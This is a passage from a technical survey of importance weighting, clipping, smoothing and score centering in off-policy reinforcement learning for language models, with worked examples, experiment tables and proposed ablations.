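Subtracting a baseline also adds bias with every weighting in the table except exact ratios. With the batch's average reward of 0.1 as the baseline, exact ratios give the correct slope for the log-odds of B, 0.21. The cap gives 0.147, a weight of 1 gives 0.09 and masking gives 0.021. All four slopes have the right sign, so with one parameter the bias only shortens the step. In a language model with billions of parameters, shrinking some tokens' contributions more than others' also changes the direction of the update.

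### How much bias a cap leaves

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured this bias for engine mismatch. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions and recorded the full distribution for the first token of each answer, so they could calculate average gradients exactly instead of estimating them from samples. They assigned fixed advantages, positive for the five most likely tokens and negative for most others. The table gives the bias in the gradient with respect to the logits, as a share of the gradient's size. The reference is the same model in 32-bit precision:

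| Number format for generation | Weight of 1 | Ratio limited to 0.9–1.1 | Ratio limited to 0.8–1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BF16 | 3.08% | 0.57% | 0.05% |
| BF16 with weights rounded to FP8 | 11.42% | 8.18% | 5.47% |

Only the part of a ratio that lies outside the limits contributes to the bias. In BF16, 0.23% of tokens had ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2, so limiting them did almost no harm. With FP8 weights, the share was 10.65%.

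Heavy smoothing brings every weight close to 1, so it would leave nearly all the bias in the first column. In BF16, that is about sixty times the bias under the looser limits. A bias of 3% may still be tolerable in a single update. The measurements cover one token per answer and involve no training, and drift from stale data can be much larger.

### What a smoothed log ratio measures

Suppose a long response consists of many choices between A and B, and the trainer averages the log ratios over all of them. The ratios average 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, but their logarithms average 0.9 × (−0.251) + 0.1 × 1.099 = −0.116. Every choice, whether A or B, then gets a weight near $e^{-0.116} = 0.89$, so the estimated reward is 0.089, slightly worse than with no weights.

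As with GSPO's average, the expected log ratio is minus the KL divergence between the policies, so a heavily smoothed log ratio estimates how far the policies have drifted apart around a token. This estimate can be useful for a trust region, but it gives almost no information about how much weight that token should have. Li accordingly uses the geometric mean of a response's ratios to decide whether to reject the response, never as a weight.

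The average log ratio is also a noisy measure of drift. In the earlier normal model, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the true average is only −0.00125, and it takes 1,600 tokens to reduce the standard error to that size. KPO's strongest filter reduces noise about as much as a plain average over 2,000 tokens, so the noise is still nearly as large as the signal. Averaging $r_t - 1 - \log r_t$, as in Trust Region Masking, works far better because this quantity is never negative. In this model, averaging it over two tokens gives the same relative accuracy as averaging the log ratio over 1,600. Real ratios have more extreme values and would need more tokens.

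The expected log ratio can never be above zero, whatever the preceding text. This also conflicts with KPO's model of drift, in which the drift is as likely to rise as to fall. Yet 35% of the filtered ratios that He and colleagues recorded were above KPO's upper limit of 1.0004. Unless the recorded probabilities were wrong, these high ratios reflect chance in which tokens the model sampled. When KPO clips tokens from good responses because their filtered ratios are above the limit, it removes them partly at random.

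### When smoothing removes real error

Smoothing can improve a ratio if the measurement error is large enough. Suppose each measured log ratio is the sum of a drift shared by neighbouring tokens, a real change specific to the token with variance $v_{\text{real}}$, and an error with variance $v_{\text{err}}$. If the last two are independent between tokens, the raw value has a mean squared error of $v_{\text{err}}$, and an average over $m$ tokens has

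$$v_{\text{real}}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right) + \frac{v_{\text{err}}}{m}.$$

The average is more accurate only if $v_{\text{err}}$ is larger than $v_{\text{real}}$, however many tokens it covers.

Engine mismatch is only sometimes an error in this sense. If the engine recorded the probability with which it sampled a token, its disagreement with the trainer belongs in the correct weight, even if rounding caused it, and smoothing would remove part of a valid correction. The mismatch is an error when the ratio is meant to measure how far training has moved the policy, as in PPO's clip, or when the recorded probability isn't the one the engine used.

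The condition probably didn't hold in the KPO experiments. For BF16, Wu and Xu measured KL divergences of 0.0006 to 0.0008, which correspond to a log-ratio variance of about 0.0015. The raw ratios that He and colleagues recorded after up to three updates had a variance of 0.19, more than a hundred times larger. The models and tests differ, but the gap is so large that most of what the filter removed was probably real change.

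The case for smoothing is strongest at the first update on a fresh batch generated in low precision. Training hasn't changed the model since it generated the batch, so $v_{\text{real}}$ is zero. Recomputing the old probabilities would solve the same problem without smoothing, but it would require an extra pass through the model.

### What each family adds and inherits

Most methods also keep two errors that come from using the token ratio, which Lei and colleagues call an inaccurate approximation of the correct weight. The ratio omits the correction for the prefix, and the advantage is stale because it reflects how the sampling policy continued the response.

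| Family | Error it adds | Error that remains | What gets too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing along the response (KPO) | Replaces a token's ratio with a local average | Missing prefix, stale advantage | Rare tokens that have become likelier |
| Average over the response (GSPO) | Brings nearly every weight close to 1 | Missing prefix, stale advantage | Whole responses, once clipped |
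| Prefix summary (MinPRO) | Distorts the size of the prefix ratio | Part of the prefix, stale advantage | Text after an unlikely token |
| Cap on each token (TIS, CISPO) | Lowers large ratios | Missing prefix, stale advantage | Rare tokens that have become likelier |
| Soft gate on each token (SAPO) | Lowers weights far from 1 | Missing prefix, stale advantage | Rare tokens |
| Damped product over the response (VESPO) | Distorts the exact weight | None besides the distortion | Long responses |
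| Token mask (PPO, IcePop, M2PO) | Removes tokens by ratio | Missing prefix, stale advantage | Rare tokens |
| Response mask (Trust Region Masking) | Removes responses by divergence | Missing prefix, stale advantage | Long responses |

Li illustrates why filtering rejects long responses with an average ratio of 1.1 per token. The product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100, so a fixed upper limit rejects the longer response. But for text from the sampling policy, the average log ratio is negative, so the typical product shrinks with length and long responses usually fall below the lower limit instead. Under the normal model above, with limits of 0.5 and 2 on the product, the typical response is rejected once it is longer than about 550 tokens.

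### Does clipping change the direction of the gradient?

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compares the clipped GRPO gradient with several alternatives. For each weight matrix, it takes the 128 input directions that account for most of each gradient and averages the angles between the clipped gradient's directions and each alternative's. The average is 0° for identical sets of directions and would be about 80° for random sets in a layer with 3,584 inputs, the width of Qwen2.5-7B.

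| Gradient compared with clipped GRPO | Relative size | Average angle |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 98% | 47.4° |
| GRPO without clipping | 20,179% | 50.7° |
| CISPO | 3,273% | 49.7° |
| Good responses only | 122% | 40.5° |
| Bad responses only | 92% | 28.0° |

The on-policy gradient was almost the same size as the clipped one, but its main directions were substantially different. The difference was larger than when the gradient came from good responses alone. The paper attributes this difference to clipping, which removes many rare tokens.

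Clipping clearly affects the gradient, since removing it changed the main directions by 50.7°. But every angle is relative to the clipped gradient, so the table doesn't show whether the unclipped gradient is closer to the on-policy one. The on-policy gradient also combined the samples into a single step, so part of its 47.4° angle from the clipped gradient may come from differences in the policy and the data. Comparing two on-policy batches would show how much of that angle is ordinary noise. The measure also ignores sign, so the angle between a gradient and its exact opposite would be 0°.

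*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) writes the PPO gradient as the unclipped gradient minus a "clipping-bias vector", the part that clipping removes. Its method shrinks the update when this vector is large, which limits the damage from a bad batch but doesn't correct its direction. The unclipped gradient is also only an approximate reference, because it ignores the prefix.

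To make clipping fall less heavily on rare tokens, the first paper proposes ACPO (adaptive clip policy optimization). It sorts tokens into five groups by their probability at sampling and gives each group its own limit,

$$\varepsilon_b = 0.2 + 3\sigma_b,$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the ratios in group $b$. With the standard deviations from the earlier fitted curve, the limit is about 0.39 for tokens with probability 0.1 and 0.22 for those with probability 0.9.

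In training with 16 updates per batch, DAPO's fixed limits clipped 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4, but only 5–15% of those above 0.8. ACPO clipped less than 20% of tokens in every probability range. DAPO's rates are surprisingly high, given that GRPO clipped only 1.22% of tokens in Zheng and colleagues' test on data more than 250 updates old.

On six mathematics benchmarks, ACPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from DAPO's 38.7% to 39.9% with 2 updates per batch, and from 36.0% to 38.7% with 16. The significance tests for these gains used repeated answers from the trained models, so they don't account for variation between training runs. A test on number puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shows how much of the gain came from wider limits alone:

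| Method | 2 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| GRPO with ACPO's average limit | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| DAPO with ACPO's widest upper limit | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| ACPO | 75.7% | 76.3% |

A single wide upper limit achieved more than half of ACPO's gain over DAPO with 2 updates per batch and more than three-quarters with 16. Adapting the limit to each group may improve results further, but the gains are not evidence that ACPO brings the gradient closer to the on-policy direction.

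### Stale advantages

Even when the token ratio is exact, the advantage still reflects the sampling policy. In the earlier two-token example, the weight of 3 for B is correct, but it multiplies the sampling policy's success rate after B (0.5) instead of the current policy's (0.6).

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, split the resulting bias into three parts. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the weight and $e$ the error in the advantage $A$. For each token, the product of weight and advantage is wrong by

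$$\Delta A + r e + \Delta e.$$

For B, with the expected final reward as the score and the weight capped at 2, the three parts of the error are −1 × 0.6 = −0.6, 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 and −1 × (−0.1) = 0.1. They add up to −0.8, the difference between 2 × 0.5 and 3 × 0.6. Correcting only the ratio would leave an error of −0.3. The last part shows that the two errors interact, so reducing one of them can make the total error worse.

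COPC (coupled off-policy correction) masks tokens with extreme ratios and also corrects the advantages. It uses a critic, a network that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. A token's advantage is normally the sum of the changes in the critic's prediction from that token onwards. COPC multiplies each later change by the ratio of the token that caused it, keeping that ratio between a lower and an upper limit.

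Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 after B, then D raises the prediction by 0.5 and C lowers it by 0.5. The current policy picks D with probability 0.6, and the sampling policy picks it with probability 0.5, so the ratios are 1.2 for D and 0.8 for C. The corrected value of B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is correct for the current policy. If the ratios are limited to 0.9–1.1, the result is 0.55. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, limited ratios give the values of a policy between the sampling policy and the current one.

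The experiments used mathematics problems with tools (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) and questions that require searching (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct):

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-trace, an older correction for returns | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| AReaL | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without corrected advantages | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

Correcting the advantages added 2.2 and 3.8 points, and without the correction the search run got much worse late in training. On AIME 2025, COPC's final accuracy was similar whether the data was 8 or 64 steps old. V-trace also corrects the returns but did worse than masking alone, so this kind of correction isn't enough by itself.

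Loosening the limits on the advantage correction improved accuracy with a strict mask but reduced it with a loose one, at all three levels of staleness tested. The formula predicts that the two corrections interact, but not in which direction. GRPO, GSPO and KPO have no critic, so they can't use the advantage correction without adding one.

### Why higher scores don't rule out bias

A model can improve even when its rewards contain no information. If rewards are random and independent of the responses, every policy has the same expected reward and the true gradient is zero. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on identical responses with identical random rewards. In the best of 16 runs, the later checkpoint's accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain was 4.5 points, or 13.7 points with a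 different set of responses. Another checkpoint improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when trained on prompts whose questions were random tokens, provided the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes two explanations for such gains. Training may bring out memorised test answers, or PPO's upper clipping limit may favour certain responses. Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems, so memorised answers can't explain all of them. They argue that random updates can strengthen abilities the model already has. Under any of these explanations, a higher score doesn't show that the update followed the gradient of the reward.

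Scores also may not show a difference between importance weights. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, training on school mathematics went almost equally well with and without the importance ratio when the clipping was the same. He et al. judged KPO by accuracy, reward, entropy, policy loss and the share of clipped tokens, none of which would reveal a biased gradient.

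A direct test would compare gradients without training on them:

1. Save two checkpoints from a real run, one as the sampling policy and a later one as the current policy.
2. Generate many responses with each, using an engine that matches the training software exactly.
3. Compute the plain policy gradient at the current checkpoint from its own responses. This is the reference, and it needs no importance weights.
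4. Compute each method's gradient at the same checkpoint from the older responses. Include a weight of 1, the unmodified token ratio and a mask that drops the same share of tokens at random.
5. Split both sets of responses into two halves with different prompts, and compare the halves.

If $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ are a method's gradients from the two halves and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the reference gradients, then

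$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g_1 - g_1) \cdot (\hat g_2 - g_2)\big] = \|\text{bias}\|^2.$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average and only the bias remains. The spread of $\hat g$ over repeated batches gives the variance. Repeating the test with older data, longer responses and tokens of different probabilities would show where each method's bias comes from.

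## Is the correction needed at all?

Training often works about as well without importance weights, as long as something else limits the updates and the data come from a fairly recent version of the model. Dropping the weights is riskier when the inference and training engines assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Studies with seemingly contradictory results often removed different parts of the ratio.

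### Removing the weight or the clip

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They made two updates per batch. One run set every importance weight to 1 but still used the importance ratio to decide which tokens to clip. Another kept the weights but did not clip. Over 300 steps, removing the weights barely affected stability and made learning only slightly worse, while removing clipping made training unstable.

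Without a clip, very large importance weights can enter the gradient, so noise from them could have caused that instability. But training was also unstable with neither the weights nor the clip, so the lack of a clip must do harm by itself.

DAPO and GSPO also remained stable without their importance weights. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, was an exception because it remained stable without the clip too. Its final reward was 0.74 with both the weights and the clip, 0.71 without the weights and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to smaller updates. When one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 0.875 in Dr. GRPO and 2.65 in GRPO. Adam would cancel a uniform reduction in the gradient, so the difference probably comes from groups like this, where the answers are nearly all wrong or nearly all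 right. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPG, a published method with neither weights nor a clip. It collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both runs, and a strong enough penalty on distance from the starting model prevented this.

These experiments test only part of the correction. With two updates per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, so the weights can matter only at the second. The trainer also recomputed the old probabilities, so no run corrected for engine mismatch. The main result is therefore that the staleness factor is not needed as a weight when the data are at most one update old.

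### Collapse without reuse

With one update per batch, every importance ratio is 1, so PPO's clipping has no effect. In this fully on-policy setting, GRPO improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps as the policy moved far from the starting model. With a weak penalty on that distance, training still collapsed, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. GRPO also deteriorated late in training on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

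Zhang and colleagues blame the collapse on the missing trust region, but engine mismatch could also explain it, because a ratio of exactly 1 leaves out the engine factor. In the VeXact experiments, matching the engines prevented a similar decline without any clip. Repeating the Countdown run with matched engines would show which explanation is right.

### Dropping confident responses

Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement for the clip that needs no old probabilities. LGPO (likelihood-gated policy optimization) computes the log-probability per token of each response under the current policy,

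$$\bar\ell = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{T},$$

and drops the response if $\bar\ell$ is above −0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.86 per token. All other responses enter the update with a weight of 1.

The motivation is a theorem about how far an update moves a distribution. Changing the probability of one outcome from $p$ to $p + \delta$ costs a KL divergence of at least about

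$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The same small change in probability therefore produces 25 times as much divergence at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. However, a gradient step doesn't change all probabilities by the same amount. For a choice between two tokens, a small step on the logits changes $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)^2$, which makes the divergence about 60,000 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues respond that Adam makes the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. But Adam rescales the combined gradient for each parameter, not each token's share of it, so the theorem is a poor explanation of why confident responses would be dangerous.

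LGPO remained stable in the fully on-policy runs where GRPO collapsed. In mathematics training with four updates per batch, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 26.0% accuracy on four benchmarks with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 34.0% and 33.0%. These differences are too small to show that LGPO learns better. One pass through the training data took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 hours with GRPO, because the LGPO trainer didn't have to recompute old probabilities. A GRPO trainer that reused the engine's recorded probabilities would narrow that difference in time.

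The method also worked with more reuse. Final rewards on Countdown were:

| Method | 8 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LGPO | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LGPO with GRPO's weights and clip | not reported | 0.70 |

On this task, a small model learned well from data up to 15 updates old without importance weights or a ratio clip. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to get worse at some higher level of staleness.

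It clearly matters which responses LGPO drops. Dropping the same share at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Dropping only confident, correct responses also led to collapse, though the time it took may have differed. LGPO removed 24.7% of all tokens, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clip. Almost half of the tokens LGPO removed had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing, and most of the rest came from bad responses.

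The gate measures the model's confidence instead of how far the policy has moved, so it is not a trust region in the usual sense. It may work by controlling entropy. In the earlier experiments on SmolLM3-3B, training only on likely tokens from bad responses ended with the model producing random text, and LGPO removes many such tokens.

### Deriving the update without a sampling policy

The usual derivation of the policy gradient assumes that the current policy generated the responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the same unweighted update without assuming anything about where they came from.

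First, suppose we want a new policy $\pi$ with a high expected reward that stays close to the current policy $\pi_t$. Maximising the expected reward minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$ gives $\pi(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{R(y)/\tau}$. For any two responses to the same prompt, this optimum satisfies

$$R_1 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} = R_2 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}.$$

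Second, since the condition holds for every pair, we can check it on responses from any source. Summing the squared difference between the two sides over all pairs in a group gives a loss.

Third, take one gradient step on that loss, starting from $\pi = \pi_t$. The log ratios are zero there, and what remains is proportional to

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

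where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. This is the plain policy gradient with a group-mean baseline and no importance weights.

The derivation makes the unweighted update legitimate on old data, but it doesn't guarantee that the update leads to the best policy. The paper gives a counterexample with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1. The sampling policy picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.58. The update to each action's logit is its sampling probability times its reward above the mean:

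| Action | Reward | Unweighted update | Exactly weighted update, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.174 | −0.008 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.132 | −0.024 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.032 |

If the data never change, the unweighted update stays the same however far the policy moves, and training converges on the second-best action. The last column shows the update with exact weights once the policy has reached probabilities of 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19. The policy's expected reward is then 0.83, so the update lowers the probability of the second action and raises that of the third. Fresh data would have the same effect, which is why dropping the weights does less harm when the sampling policy is updated often. Clipping would limit how far the policy moves in the wrong direction, but wouldn't correct the direction.

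Importance weights made little difference in the paper's experiments on school mathematics, which used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and included a setting with data 8 to 23 updates old. Plain REINFORCE, which had no clipping, collapsed. Widening the clipping limits from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3 sped up unweighted training without destabilising it, except when all the data came from the initial model. Raising GRPO's learning rate did not close the gap, so the wider limits did more than make the updates larger.

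### Subtracting a pull towards the sampler

Another way to avoid importance weights is to remove one particular error that appears without them. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the score, $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages zero when the current policy picks the token. When the sampling policy $q$ picks it, the average $\bar s$ is usually not zero, and the expected unweighted update after a given prefix is

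$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

"Drift" here means a pull on the update, not the distance between the policies. The pull depends only on the average reward, so it contains no information about which token was better. When the average reward is positive, the pull moves the current policy towards the sampling policy.

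In the earlier two-action example, the score with respect to the log-odds of B is 0.7 for action B and −0.3 for action A, and its average under the sampling policy is −0.2. If both actions earned 1, there would be nothing to learn, but the unweighted update would still push B's probability down from 0.3 towards the sampler's 0.1. With the actual rewards, the update of 0.07 is the sum of a drift of −0.02 and a signal of 0.09.

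Score centering subtracts $\bar s$ from each token's score, which leaves a slope of 0.09. This is below the true slope of 0.21 because the method removes the pull but still weights each action by how often the old policy chose it. Score centering can also be combined with capped ratios by subtracting the average of the weighted score, which gives a slope of 0.147 with a cap of 2.

Subtracting the batch's average reward gives the same results in this example because there is only one choice. But in a long response, the expected advantage is positive after a promising beginning and negative after a mistake, so subtracting a group mean doesn't remove the pull at every token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* confirms that capped or clipped token ratios generally produce bias when a group-mean baseline is used alone. If a single ratio is used for the whole response,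 score centering adds nothing once the trainer subtracts the group mean.

The method needs the sampler's distribution over next tokens. In practice, the engine returns the 128 largest log-probabilities and the trainer fills in the rest from its own distribution. Run times were within 1% of the baselines.

Marek and Ryabinin argue that engine mismatch is harmful because the sampler changes along with the trainer. Each update pulls the trainer towards a slightly biased copy of itself, the sampler then receives the new weights, and the bias reappears. They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B by adding a small fixed offset to the sampler's weights. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable when the sampler never changed. When the sampler followed the trainer, this reward scheme was the least stable of the three they tried. This supports the feedback explanation, although the offset was artificial.

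Further experiments compared correction methods with one update per batch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they reduced the precision of the sampler in stages:

| Sampler precision | Unweighted policy gradient | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | Stable, 58% | Similar | Similar |
| FP8 with a 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

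The percentages are training accuracy. Score centering had a clear advantage only at the most extreme setting. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe because differences between the methods would have taken too long to appear with a milder one.

Remedies for staleness did not always work for engine mismatch. On Qwen3-0.6B, PPO and DAPO did not collapse when the engine received new weights only every 64 updates, but they did with an 8-bit sampler or with noise in the sampler's weights. Their clips are designed for ratios that change because the policy changes. The experiment clipped the total ratio, however, so it did not test PPO with a separate correction for the engine factor. With stale data, score centering worked best when combined with capped or masked ratios, as one would expect from the gap between 0.09 and 0.21 in the example.

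*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) keeps the ratio but uses it as a penalty. The method starts from the same kind of optimum as the three-step derivation, but stays close to the sampling policy, and multiplies the centred score by $R - \beta \log r$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 3 lowers this coefficient by 0.11, so tokens that have already become more likely get less reinforcement. *Regularized Score Centering* adds a similar penalty to score centering.

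### The case for keeping the correction

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, regard the token ratio as an inherent part of the objective. They argue that an update not weighted by this ratio no longer follows their first-order approximation of the expected reward.

The argument is weaker for the gradient than for the objective. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, the exact weight for every token is about 1 plus the sum of all the $\delta$s in the response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the token ratio includes only one of these 1,000 corrections, which are all of the same order, so it is barely closer to the exact weight than a weight of 1 is. Score centering may be a better reason to keep the token ratio. If the ratio is uncapped, it makes the average score zero after every prefix, which removes the pull towards the sampler.

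Experiments with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base are strong evidence for correcting engine mismatch. The model was trained on 4,096 mathematics problems, with generation in FP8, training in BF16 and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. With one update per batch, removing the capped engine ratio from the most stable method tested caused rapid collapse and a sharp fall in entropy. Routing replay reduced the mismatch, but the uncorrected run still collapsed.

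Their runs with two, four and eight updates per batch all kept the importance weight, so they don't show that the weight needs to include the staleness factor.

The choice of method also matters on very stale data, where the methods Lei and colleagues tested had a spread of about 11 points. This spread does not measure how much importance weights help, because the methods also differed in clipping, and the geometric mean of the prefix, which stays close to 1, came within a point of the best.

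### Where the experiments differ

The two sides mostly tested different corrections:

| Study | Model | Age of data, in updates | Weight removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3B, no experts | 0–1 | Staleness factor | Little change |
| *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* | 1.5B, no experts | Up to 23 | Token ratio | Little change |
| *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* | 30B, mixture of experts | 0–7 | GSPO's average ratio | Little change |
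| Marek and Ryabinin, FP8 | 30B, mixture of experts | 0 | Engine factor | Stable |
| Zheng and colleagues, FP8 | 30B, mixture of experts | 0 | Engine factor | Rapid collapse |

The last two rows conflict most directly, since both studies used models from the same family and generated responses in FP8. However, Marek and Ryabinin limited responses to 1,024 tokens, while Zheng and colleagues allowed 32 times as many, and small errors can accumulate more over longer responses. Length is a likely explanation for the conflict but not an established one, because the starting checkpoints and batch sizes also differed.

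The length of training may matter as well. The main ablation by Zhang and colleagues ran for 300 steps, or 600 updates. In the FlashREINFORCE experiments, Hu and colleagues kept the token ratios but replaced PPO's clip with a rule that drops whole responses whose average divergence is too high. With data about four updates old, training stayed stable for 6,000 updates. The problems in two other versions appeared only after update 600. Without the rule, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, and a version that masked individual tokens collapsed near update 1,200.

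The staleness weight is therefore probably unnecessary when training a small model on short tasks with fairly fresh data. The evidence doesn't cover omitting the engine factor for long responses from a mixture-of-experts model, nor does it cover data hundreds of updates old.

### An ablation for heavy smoothing

KPO's filtered ratios have a variance of about 0.0001, so using them as weights is nearly the same as setting every weight to 1. The experiments without weights suggest that the clipped version of KPO may benefit mainly from applying its clip to a smoother measure of drift, and hardly at all from the smoothed weights.

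Two results count against a simple version of this hypothesis. KPO also beat GRPO and GSPO without a clip, so clipping can't explain all of the gains. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried keeping only responses whose geometric mean ratio was within 0.1% of 1. As much as 99% of the data failed this test, and training collapsed, so a tight clip on an average ratio doesn't guarantee stability.

The way to decide is to vary the weight and the clip separately:

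| Weight | Tokens to drop | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered ratio | Chosen by the filtered ratio | Clipped KPO |
| 1 | Chosen by the filtered ratio | Tests the clip without the smoothed weight |
| Filtered ratio | Chosen by the raw ratio | Tests the smoothed weight without the smoothed clip |
| 1 | Chosen by the raw ratio | Removes smoothing from both |
| 1 | Chosen at random | Tests whether the choice of tokens matters |

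The second run matters most, because if it matches the first over several random seeds, the smoothed weights are unnecessary. If the third matches the first instead, the smoothed clip is unnecessary. Every run should drop the same share of tokens and treat the filtered ratio as a constant. Two more runs without a clip, one with filtered weights and one with every weight set to 1, would test whether smoothing explains the success of unclipped KPO.
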